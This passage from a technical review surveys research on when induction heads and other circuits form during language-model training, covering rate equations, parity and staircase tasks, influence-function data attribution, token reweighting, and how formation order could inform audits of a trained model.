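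The equation has no term for the learning rate, the vocabulary or the type of text, so $T$ may need refitting when these change. The effect of context length also depends on the task. Longer contexts make induction heads form earlier here, because longer stretches of ordinary text supply more tokens and more repeated word pairs per step. In the item-label proof, a longer list only added distractors, and the formation time grew with the square of the list's length.

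### Whether the circuit forms at all

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads in these experiments. To find out how much repetition a model needs, the researchers trained 60 models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens, based on the word-pair statistics of web text. They varied the frequency and reliability of repeated tokens. *Frequency*, $F$, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. *Reliability*, $R$, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, and two of those four (A and E) are followed by the same token as before, so $F = 0.4$ and $R = 0.5$.

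The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}.$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the token that followed the earlier occurrence has to follow again about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, this rises to about 89%. The researchers fitted this curve to the same 60 models it describes, so it is less well tested than their formula for when the heads form. The curve also doesn't account for dependence between neighboring tokens. In a further experiment, no induction heads formed when each token was independent of the one before it, even with both properties set to 90%.

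The random seed can matter too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of each of five Pythia models. Some runs of the smaller models ended with a model that couldn't continue a simple repeated pattern, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful runs also learned the pattern at different times. The test required the right token to rank first on a single prompt, which is stricter than checking for an induction head. Still, for small models, a rule based on the data may give only a probability.

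### A date from previous-token attention

Another approach is to watch a run for a precursor. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tracks the best previous-token head and the best induction head in each model, and dates both to the step at which their attention score crosses 0.5. In five Pythia models, the dates had a nearly constant ratio:

$$t_{\text{induction}} \approx 1.241 \times t_{\text{previous-token}}.$$

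If previous-token attention crosses the threshold at step 800, for example, the forecast for induction is step 993.

Dong then fixed the constant and applied it to six other Pythia models. All six forecasts fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5.0%. Forecasts that used only the previous-token score at step 512, when induction was still at its baseline, had a median error of 12.8%. Forecasts based on randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5%. In OLMo 1B, a model from a different family, the measured ratio was 1.244.

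The result is useful, but its precision is hard to judge. After step 512, Pythia's next public checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, each about double the one before, while the two heads' dates differ by only 24%. Dong estimates the dates by interpolation, and other thresholds and interpolation methods gave median errors of 4.4% to 13.0%. The OLMo figure may be even less reliable, because *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* puts the earliest OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have emerged.

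The six test models also resemble the five used for the fit. Five of the six are versions trained on the same data with duplicates removed, and all the Pythia models share a batch size and context length. The set-up formula would therefore predict the same date for all of them, without any measurements from inside the model. Dong doesn't compare this forecast with the one based on the precursor, so it isn't clear how much the precursor adds. A better test would use runs with different batch sizes and data, and checkpoints every few dozen steps.

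*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) also reports that, in a language model, the previous-token step became usable before the rest of the circuit, even though the highest-ranked heads kept changing. This supports Dong's choice to score the best head at each checkpoint instead of following one head.

Dong presents the forecast as a counterexample to the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing is random. The two results are compatible, because the time a circuit forms can vary between seeds and still be predictable from something measured within the same run.

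The precursor itself may form with little warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the attention pattern best supported by the training data jumped from nearly uniform to previous-token at around 300 training examples. The theory concerns the amount of data, not the number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out forecasts of timing. But if previous-token heads form this abruptly in language models, Dong's forecast can begin only after that abrupt change.

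### Dong's rate equation

Dong explains the constant ratio with a theory borrowed from the physics of crystals, in which a crystal starts to grow only after enough atoms happen to line up. The rate at which a circuit with $K$ parts forms is

$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as heads not yet used for something else, and $\nu$ is how often attempts to form it occur during training. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of relevant training data. $D$ is the rate at which partly built circuits break down. The average wait for the circuit to form is proportional to $1/J$.

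The exponential comes from the strong assumption that all $K$ parts must line up in the same attempt and that a partial set gives no benefit. If each part lines up independently with probability $p = e^{-\beta}$, all of them do so with probability $p^K$. With $p = 1/10$, a three-part circuit succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts.

The equation also implies that if the drive is too weak, $D$ exceeds the first term and the circuit won't form however long the model trains. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%.

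If the other factors cancel, the equation predicts that the waiting time for a circuit with $K$ parts is $e^{\beta(K-1)}$ times that for a precursor with one part. If induction counts as two parts, a ratio of 1.241 gives $\beta \approx 0.22$, so each further part would lengthen the wait by only about a quarter. Dong's explanation is that parts of real circuits that are useful alone form early, which leaves only a small joint step.

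That is plausible, but the ratio is weak evidence for the theory. Any process that speeds up or slows down both heads together would produce a constant ratio. Dong counts four parts in the circuit for the name-copying task, and its ratio of 2.1 gives a similar $\beta$, but that comparison was made after the ratio was known. For the circuits of two to four parts that Dong measured directly, a straight line fits about as well as an exponential.

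### A task in which a partial circuit earns nothing

The assumption that partial circuits give no benefit holds exactly for parity. Let each input bit independently be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the right answer be the product of three of them, $y = x_1x_2x_3$. A model that uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$ does no better than guessing, because $x_3$ is equally likely to keep or flip the sign of $x_1x_2$.

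Suppose that a network already picks out $x_1$, and that two more components, with weights $w$ and $v$, each have to pick out one of the other bits:

$$f = x_1\Bigl(\sum_j w_j x_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k v_k x_k\Bigr).$$

With the loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$ and every $w_j$ at zero, gradient flow changes $w_j$ at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[y\,x_1x_j\sum_k v_kx_k\Bigr] = \begin{cases} v_3 & \text{if } j=2,\\ v_2 & \text{if } j=3,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

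If $v$ is also zero, the gradient on $w$ is exactly zero for every bit, so it can't be used to tell which bits are missing, or even whether any are. If $v$ has small random values, $w$ moves slowly towards $x_2$ or $x_3$, depending on which of $v_2$ and $v_3$ is larger. Once $v$ has settled on $x_3$, $w$ moves towards $x_2$ at full speed. A missing part is therefore easy to find from the gradient only when the other parts are in place.

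Dong used such a task to test whether waiting time depends on the number of missing parts or on the size of the whole circuit. Small two-layer transformers read random bits and, at marked positions, had to output the parity of $K$ bits at fixed places in the preceding text. Dong first trained them on parities of fewer bits, adding one bit at a time, so that they started the test with some parts already built. Some of the training data continued to exercise those parts.

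| Parts in the full circuit | Already built | Missing | Median wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5,412 |

The waits differ by at most a factor of 1.37 and don't grow steadily with the size of the circuit. When models started with no parts built, the wait grew about 13-fold over the range of circuit sizes. The number of missing parts therefore matters more than the total number, but the uncertainty is large, since the 95% intervals for all three medians include everything from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. In groups with fewer missing parts, the medians differed by up to a factor of 1.86, even after Dong adjusted the procedure to correct for side effects of exercising the built parts.

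The result also doesn't depend on the crystal analogy. In the worked example, a network that already has $x_1$ faces the same problem as one learning a two-bit parity from scratch, because $x_1$ doesn't affect what remains to be learned.

An earlier version of Dong's experiment shows how easy it is to miscount parts. The target was the sum of the previous $K$ tokens modulo 64. When two neighbouring positions both followed this rule, subtracting one sum from the other gave a shortcut that needed only two earlier tokens, whatever $K$ was. Models with $K \geq 3$ learned the shortcut, and Dong withdrew those results as measurements of how the wait grows with $K$.

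### What removing heads from Pythia shows

To test whether real circuits also need all their parts, Dong removed single heads from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 16,000. Dong tested seven abilities, including subject–verb agreement, counting and the name-copying task. If each of $K$ parts contributed an equal share, removing one would leave $1 - 1/K$ of the ability, or 50–83% in these cases. Less than that remained in all 32 cases Dong counted, and the median remaining was 17%. Removing a random head outside the circuit typically left the ability intact.

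Selection explains some of this. Dong counted a case only if at least two heads were individually necessary, meaning the ability collapsed when any one of them was removed, so large drops were partly guaranteed. The cases also include the same models at successive checkpoints, so they are less independent than the reported significance test assumes.

More importantly, these ablations, like others, don't show how the parts formed. A previous-token head could reduce the loss somewhat throughout its formation and still be necessary for induction afterwards.

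### The unproved mixing assumption

Dong's formula for the ratio also assumes mixing, which means that before the circuit forms, the noise from sampling training data moves the weights around enough that their starting values no longer matter. Each attempt would then have the same chance of success however long training had lasted, so waiting times would be memoryless, like the wait for a six when rolling a die. Dong states that nobody has proved this for transformers trained by gradient descent.

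As a partial check, Dong measured how waiting times varied across 60 seeds. On easy versions of the summing task, the waiting times were nearly identical. On the hardest versions, their spread was close to what a memoryless process would produce after an initial delay. This is consistent with mixing but doesn't establish it, because each seed also gives the network different starting weights, and the spread could come from those rather than from noise during training.

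In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of starting weights and random data on how long networks take to learn parity. Learning times were similar when they restarted training from the same weights with different data, but varied a lot with different starting weights. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have if training were a blind search. They conclude that gradient descent makes steady progress that the loss doesn't show.

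Dong attributes the difference to the amount of noise, arguing that chance dominates steady progress unless each step uses enough data. That may be right for the hardest artificial tasks, but the accuracy of the Pythia forecast suggests that the timing of induction is more regular. If the delay between the two heads were memoryless, with an average of 24% of the previous-token head's date, forecasts for single runs would have a median error of about 12% even with the correct constant. The Pythia forecast's median error was 5%, which fits a fairly predictable process better, though six models are too few to settle the matter.

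The evidence from language models covers two families, Pythia and OLMo, and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Several of Dong's experiments have only two or three runs per condition. The advance forecasts cover only induction.

### When each new part earns a reward

A small change to the parity task makes the gradient informative at every stage. A staircase task adds easier terms that lead up to the full product:

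$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

Suppose the network has found some of the bits and multiplies them by one more. The table shows which extra bit, if any, makes the product correlate with the target.

| Bits already found | Parity, $x_1x_2x_3$ | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| None | No bit | $x_1$ |
| $x_1$ | No bit | $x_2$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |

In the staircase, the gradient points to $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, so it predicts the order as well as the next step. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares the staircase with the parity in wide two-layer networks with $d$ input bits. These networks can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but they need more than that to learn the parity.

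In their follow-up, *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure the difficulty by the largest *leap*, the most new bits that a network has to find at once. They conjecture that with $d$ inputs, a leap of $L$ bits takes about $d^{L-1}$ training steps, or $d$ if the leap is a single bit. With 100 inputs, a leap of two would take on the order of 100 steps, and a leap of four about a million. They proved a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, in two-layer networks that train one layer at a time. This measure agrees with Dong's test, since the leap counts only the missing parts.

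Even for a large leap, the gradient usually contains some signal, because random starting weights rarely cancel exactly. According to Abbe and colleagues, the initial gradient for a parity of $k$ bits has a signal of about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for the relevant inputs and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for the others. With three relevant bits among 100, these are about 0.01 and 0.0001. The random error in an average over $m$ examples is about $1/\sqrt m$, so measuring the larger signal takes more than 10,000 examples, or more than a million with four relevant bits. A forecaster could in principle measure this gradient on far more data than one training step uses, but the number of examples needed rises quickly with each additional missing part.

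### Predicting which component comes next

The closest thing to a general forecast of order comes from Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, who study two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In such a network, most neurons are dormant at first, with weights too small to affect the output. The theory gives each dormant neuron a utility,

$$\mathcal U_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\bigr],$$

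where $f_i$ is the neuron's output and $r$ is the error left by the active neurons. A neuron with high utility grows quickly. When one becomes active, the loss falls, the remaining error changes and the competition starts again.

In the simplest case, a neuron with starting size $s$ and constant utility $\mathcal U$ takes time $-\ln s / (2\,\mathcal U)$ to become active. Two neurons that both start at 0.01, with utilities of 0.5 and 0.4, would take 4.6 and 5.8 units of time. But if the second started at 0.03, it would take only 4.4 and become active first. A forecast therefore needs the starting sizes as well as the gradients, especially when the utilities are close.

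Kunin and colleagues used the theory to predict the order in which networks learn the parts of a modular addition problem, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies it to combining a sequence of elements. The method works because dormant neurons influence one another only through the remaining error. But the components of an induction circuit also take one another's outputs as input. The utility of the matching step, for example, changes as the previous-token head and output map form, so a ranking of the components at one checkpoint may be wrong by the next.

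When several components are equally useful, the order in which they form may depend entirely on the starting weights. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute 16 separate parities, each of three input bits. The models learned the parities in sudden steps, and the order varied with the random seed, so it can't be forecast from the task alone. Gradients measured early in the same run might still predict it, since Barak and colleagues found that starting weights largely determine learning times.

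Instead of measuring gradients, researchers can test what a checkpoint lacks. In Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the other parts of the circuit must already have been largely in place. Because the test used patterns from the later checkpoint, it can explain the improvement only after it has happened. For a known circuit, however, researchers can write down the correct pattern in advance, as Singh and colleagues did when they tested whether their checkpoints could already copy.

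A gradient forecast can therefore work in principle if the next component would lower the loss given the present state of the others, and if its gradient is large enough to measure and clearly larger than those of competing components. The output map at the start of the item-label task meets these conditions, as does each step of a staircase. A parity with several missing parts meets them poorly, because each part's gradient is tiny and depends on the random starting weights. If all the other missing parts are at exactly zero, the gradient is zero too.

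In a language model, an attention head's total gradient combines every use the head might have, so a large value doesn't show that the head is about to join a particular circuit. To isolate the part of the gradient that matters for that circuit, researchers have to know which change in the weights would build the component. For a familiar circuit, they could find this out by examining a finished model and then test the forecast on new runs, but they wouldn't know which part of the gradient to measure for a circuit that nobody has seen before.

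## Changing the training data to move a component's formation

Once researchers know which change in the weights would build a component, they can look for the training text that pushes the weights in that direction and retrain the model with more or less of it. Several groups have used this method to shift when the induction circuit forms. Their results are less useful for explaining why one component forms before another, because most changes to the text affect the whole circuit.

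### Scoring text by its effect on one head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, rank training text with influence functions. These estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted for slightly more. Suppose that example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss. The best weights then move by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

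where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Dividing by it makes the movement small in directions where the loss curves steeply. A measure $f$ of the model's behaviour then changes by $\varepsilon$ times the influence of $z$:

$$\mathcal I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and its loss has a curvature of 3. If the gradient from $z$ is −0.6 and $f$ rises by 0.5 per unit of weight, the influence is $-0.5 \times \tfrac13 \times (-0.6) = 0.1$. The influence is positive, so repeating $z$ should increase $f$.

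Influence functions usually cover all the weights in a model, with $f$ as the loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues restrict the weights to those of one attention head and choose an $f$ that measures what the head does. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct token in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the average attention to the preceding token, and the weights are further restricted to the query and key matrices.

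Even for one head, the exact Hessian is large. In the smallest model they study, Pythia 14M, a head's query and key matrices have 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has about 67 million entries. They use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the two factors of a weight matrix's gradient, its input $x$ and the error signal $g$ at its output, as independent. The Hessian then splits into two much smaller matrices:

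$$H \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb E[xx^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

These matrices have about 20,000 entries in total here, and inverting each separately gives the inverse of the whole. EK-FAC keeps the directions this approximation identifies but re-estimates the curvature along each from the gradients of individual examples. The query and key matrices share one block because each affects the other's gradient. The value and output matrices each have their own block, and the head's score is the sum over the blocks.

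The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which isn't true while a circuit is forming. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, point out that the classical formula is ill-defined at such checkpoints. The scores are therefore best used to rank text, and evidence about causes has to come from retraining.

### Removing and repeating the highest-ranked text

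The text that ranked highest for induction heads was very repetitive. It included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its main induction head formed, and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In one set of runs, they inserted extra copies of the selected sequences shortly before or during the head's formation. In another, they left the selected sequences in place but discarded their gradients.

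Extra copies made the induction head form earlier, and discarding the gradients delayed or weakened it. Doing the same with randomly chosen text had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads when the text was ranked for those heads.

A stricter control used text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are). The highest-ranked text still had a larger effect, so the ranking captures more than simple repetition. The ranking worked less well when $f$ measured only where the induction head attended, which suggests that the text helps the head copy as well as match.

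In a follow-up experiment, a language model extracted about 900 patterns from the highest-ranked examples for Pythia 14M and wrote programs to generate artificial text like them. Adding this text to the training data increased the induction score by 10–16% in the four models by the end of the formation window. In the smallest model, the score rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

In the experiments with natural text, the scores eventually reached similar levels whether the researchers added or removed the selected examples. These examples therefore affect how soon the head forms, but it can form without them. In another test, the induction score kept rising even when the researchers discarded the gradients of 95% of the sequences in the window.

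The influential text was also spread evenly through the period they analysed, so the sudden rise in the induction score didn't come from an unusual batch of data. The three-number model would predict this, since its loss falls suddenly under a constant training signal.

The retraining tests are good evidence that the selected text affects when the circuit forms, but weaker evidence about which component the text acts on. The influence score covers only the chosen head's weights, while retraining on a text changes every weight in the model. Repetitive text could speed up an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head that feeds it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these upstream effects. Performance on later tokens in a text also rose and fell with the induction score, but the selected text could have improved both.

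Tracking only one head can also mislead. In Pythia 160M, the intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. A researcher who tracked only that head would conclude that the data had harmed induction, even if the model as a whole had barely changed.

### The same text can help or harm

Lee and colleagues tested whether the timing of extra training on repeated patterns matters. In each run, they trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps, starting from the same weights and using the same data in the same order. They multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window per run. An induction token completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same text.

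Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it had little effect on when they formed. From step 3,000, it made them form earlier, at about step 5,000 in the earliest case.

To predict these effects, the researchers slightly changed the ordinary model's weights and measured whether its losses on different induction tokens rose and fell together. Early in training the losses tended not to, which suggests that learning one repeated pattern interfered with learning others. Later the losses moved together more, and extra weight on those tokens became helpful.

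One possible explanation is that, before the circuit starts to form, the model learns to predict these tokens in ways that don't generalise, such as memorising common pairs. This early learning could get in the way of the final solution, as in the Markov-chain and biography experiments. However, each window had only one run, so other random seeds might give different boundaries between harmful and helpful periods.

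Chen and colleagues took influential text from early, middle and late parts of their analysed period, and all of it sped up induction. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result because Chen and colleagues always inserted the text between steps 1,400 and 1,500, when the head was already forming, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the timing. Text from different parts of the dataset can therefore be equally useful and still do harm if the model sees it too soon.

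### Reweighting single tokens

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start with a desired change inside a model and calculate which change in the training data should produce it. They use susceptibilities, which measure how each component responds when a particular token counts for more in training. They study the small two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, which has 16 attention heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head.

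Let $\chi$ be the matrix of these values, with one row per head and one column per token. If $dh$ is a small change in the weights given to tokens, the predicted change in the heads is $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate patterns:

$$\chi = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each $v_k$ is a pattern across tokens, $u_k$ is the pattern across heads that it affects, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the connection. The smallest change in the data that shifts the heads by $u_k$ is $v_k/\sigma_k$. In this model, the second pattern links induction tokens to the induction circuit. It explains only about 2% of the variation in susceptibilities, compared with 96% for the first.

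Wang and Murfet therefore scored each token on the second pattern, where strongly negative scores mark induction tokens. They trained models in which the loss on tokens scoring below −2 was multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens scoring above 0 kept their normal weight, and the weight changed gradually in between, so a token scoring −1 had a weight of 2.5 when the multiplier was 4. They trained four models for each multiplier, each with a different random seed.

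Induction heads almost completely failed to form when the weight was zero. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with the fourfold weight often had three.

A token with a loss weight of zero stays in the text, so the model can still use it to predict other tokens, but predicting it correctly doesn't lower the loss. The experiment therefore shows that repetition in the input isn't enough to build the circuit, and that the loss must also reflect how well the model predicts what comes next in a repeated sequence. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) likewise suppressed induction throughout training on natural text by excluding from the loss the tokens that induction would predict correctly.

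Previous-token heads changed in a similar way, becoming weaker when induction tokens had no weight and developing sooner when those tokens had more weight. If previous-token heads formed only because the preceding word helps with ordinary predictions, removing the reward for induction should have made little difference to them. The result suggests that these first-layer heads form partly because induction heads in the second layer use their output.

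But the reweighting affected more than induction. When the weight was zero, the heads also responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, and a previous-token head could help predict some of these without an induction head. All three settings that changed the weights changed them for the same set of tokens, so no control reweighted an equal number of other tokens. Part of the effect on previous-token heads could therefore come from losing other useful training signals.

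The theory behind the method is exact only for very small changes, and multiplying a loss by zero or four is a large change. In a separate experiment, Wang and Murfet used the method on a bracket-classification task that models can solve either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by just counting them. One change to the data made all 100 retrained models count, as intended. Another shifted models towards checking the nesting, also as intended. According to the theory, it should have done this by making counting less favoured, but it instead made checking the nesting more favoured.

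Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The method also depends on a finished model that already has the circuit, as does a gradient forecast for a language model.

### Binding, matching and transport

*What Should Data Teach?* measures three steps of the circuit separately. *Binding* attaches a value to its cue, as a previous-token head does. *Matching* finds the value whose cue fits the current token, and *transport* carries that value to the output. The test prompts contain two cues, each followed by its value at a fixed distance, and then repeat one of the cues.

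Binding is measured by how much more a value attends to its own cue than to positions at other distances. For matching, let $q$ be the position of the repeated cue, $v^+$ the correct value and $v^-$ the other one. A head's matching score is

$$B = \text{attention}(q \to v^+) - \text{attention}(q \to v^-).$$

For transport, let $o(j)$ be what the head would write if it attended only to position $j$, and let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the output directions of the two values. The score is

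$$C = \bigl(o(v^+) - o(v^-)\bigr)\cdot(u^+ - u^-).$$

In ordinary training, binding became usable first, while the model still showed little ability to match. But both are measured by attention scores, which favour this order, so the scores don't show which weights started to change first. The transport score doesn't depend on where the head attends, so it could show separately when the output map formed, but the reported timing is for binding and matching.

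The researchers chose training text by applying mechanistic data attribution to a 350-million-parameter model. They ranked examples for two steps, binding and matching. For the first 40% of an early training period, they used text that ranked highly for both steps, and for the rest they used text that ranked highly for matching. They compared this schedule with using matching text throughout, and with using rankings from a later checkpoint, after the circuit had formed. The table shows each score's average between 0.1 and 1.2 billion tokens.

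| Ranking checkpoint | Order of text | Binding | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| While matching formed | both steps, then matching | 0.713 | 0.307 |
| While matching formed | matching only | 0.708 | 0.296 |
| After the circuit formed | both steps, then matching | 0.700 | 0.290 |
| After the circuit formed | matching only | 0.714 | 0.271 |

Matching varied by 13% between the best and worst conditions, and binding by only 2%. The choice of text therefore changed how far matching lagged behind binding, but binding still came first. This is the closest any of these experiments on language models comes to changing the order. The differences are small enough that more runs would be needed to confirm them.

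In a separate experiment, 160-million-parameter models were trained on the same selected examples in three different orders. After 2.5 billion tokens, overall perplexity was 7.669 when text for both steps came before matching text, 7.687 when the two were mixed and 7.702 when matching text came first. The largest difference is 0.4%, each order was run only once, and the ranking was reversed on web text. Perplexity measures prediction, so these results don't show whether putting matching text first made the model learn to match before it could bind.

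### How long the benefit lasts

The largest experiment in *What Should Data Teach?* trained two models with 1.485 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of selected text at the start, while the other got the same text scattered through training.

The model with the early selection finished with a perplexity of 12.503, 0.4% lower than the other model's 12.558. It reached the other model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. Both models were improving so slowly by then that a small difference in perplexity corresponded to a large difference in training tokens.

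The 0.4% gain at 100 billion tokens comes from only one run of each kind. In three shorter comparisons, with different starting weights and 3 billion tokens each, the gain was 1.0–1.6%. The early benefit therefore seems real, but it is less certain that the 0.4% gain would recur.

It is also unclear whether the circuit accounts for the lasting gain. When the researchers tracked a fixed set of heads, the early advantage in matching had disappeared by 100 billion tokens. Early matching might still have produced the gain by helping the model learn other things sooner. But moving repetitive text to the start also leaves slightly less of it for the rest of training, which could improve the final result without involving the circuit. A run that began with equally repetitive text, selected without regard to the circuit, would help separate these explanations.

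Fittschen and colleagues found that a much larger head start mostly faded. They first trained models on different kinds of data, then replaced the vocabulary and continued training on English. After 10 million words of English, the best earlier training on English, German or Turkish had lowered perplexity by 35–45% relative to starting from random weights. Earlier training on sequences of grammatical labels, such as "noun" and "verb", had lowered it by 20%. Models trained on those labels had formed induction heads with no words in their training data, so the circuit depends more on patterns of repetition than on the meaning of the text.

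By the end of 100-million-word runs, long after ordinary models had formed their own induction heads, the advantage had shrunk to about 4% for models that had started on English and disappeared for those that had started on grammatical labels. Models that had first seen only 1 million words of a natural language were 24–51% worse than ordinary ones after 10 or 30 million words of English, for reasons still unknown.

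### Why the date moves more easily than the order

The three-number model suggests why changing the amount of repetitive text would move the whole circuit without reordering it. Let $a$ be the previous-token step, $b$ the matching step and $c$ the output map. Suppose that the full circuit earns a reward of weight $w$, and that $a$ and $c$ are also useful alone, with weights $\rho$ and $\kappa$:

$$L = \tfrac{w}{2}(1-abc)^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(1-c)^2.$$

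Under gradient flow, the difference between their squares changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(a^2-c^2)}{dt} = 2\rho\,a(1-a) - 2\kappa\,c(1-c).$$

The weight $w$ cancels out, so if $a$ and $c$ start equal and $\rho$ is larger than $\kappa$, $a$ reaches every threshold below 1 before $c$ does, however large $w$ is. Adding more text that only the complete circuit can predict speeds up both components but can't reverse their order. The order can change only if the data changes how much each component improves prediction on its own.

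Changing real text never changes $w$ alone, because a repeated phrase also rewards memorised pairs and longer sequences. Still, the experiments mostly fit this account. Reweighting induction tokens shifted the formation of previous-token and induction heads in the same direction, and no language-model experiment reported a reversal. Toy tasks give more control over single components. For example, extra characters slowed matching and extra labels slowed copying.

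*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* already provides data for a more direct test. Its artificial sequences follow word-pair statistics, so apart from repetition, the current token should contain nearly everything that helps predict the next one. A previous-token head would therefore be of little use on its own. Researchers could use the weights of the models trained on these sequences to determine when the previous-token head and the induction head each formed. If the previous-token head still formed first, its usefulness for predicting ordinary word sequences couldn't be the reason.

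## What formation order could tell an auditor

An auditor of a finished model can't start with experiments on its training, because the training is over. The auditor has to infer from the training record how the model acquired a capability. The answer can matter for safety. If fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) only connected components that the model already had, withholding the fine-tuning data may not prevent the capability, because other training could also connect them. If the capability was a side effect of training for something else, there may be other side effects that nobody has looked for.

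### Four claims about a model's past

| Claim | Record needed | How formation order could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability arose in a certain phase of training | Checkpoints from both sides of the phase boundary, tested in the same way | Some components are missing before the boundary, and the circuit works after it |
| It reused existing components | The last checkpoint before the capability appeared, with a measure of each component | The components worked before the capability appeared, and the capability depends on them afterwards |
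| Certain data caused it | The data in the order the model saw them, checkpoints, and the means to retrain | The components start forming after the data arrive |
| Training aimed at it directly | The training examples with their targets or rewards | Hardly at all |

It is hard to show that a capability was absent before a training phase began. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost induction late in training, when its best prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. If fine-tuning then restored induction, comparing the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning would wrongly suggest that induction first formed during fine-tuning. A capability can also remain in the weights without showing in behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make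 models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appear to hide it instead.

One way to look for hidden ability is to give a checkpoint a little training that contains no information about the right answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this using reinforcement learning with random rewards. It compares OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from the end of pretraining with checkpoints from the start and end of mid-training, the next phase. An improvement under random rewards suggests that the checkpoint already had much of the ability.

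The checkpoints also have to be comparable. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse, apparently because they had not completed their learning-rate schedule. A capability that appears near the end of a phase may therefore come more from the schedule than from that phase's data. A switch to a chat format can also be mistaken for a change in the model, so *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which traces what models output about themselves across 66 checkpoints, tests the later training stages on raw text as well.

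Timing is weak evidence that a dataset caused a component to form, because everything that forms after the dataset arrives could in principle be its effect. Mechanistic data attribution can narrow down the candidates, but confirming them takes retraining. Barez and colleagues note that researchers seldom do this at realistic scales because of the cost. They describe one exception, in which three 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on differently filtered data.

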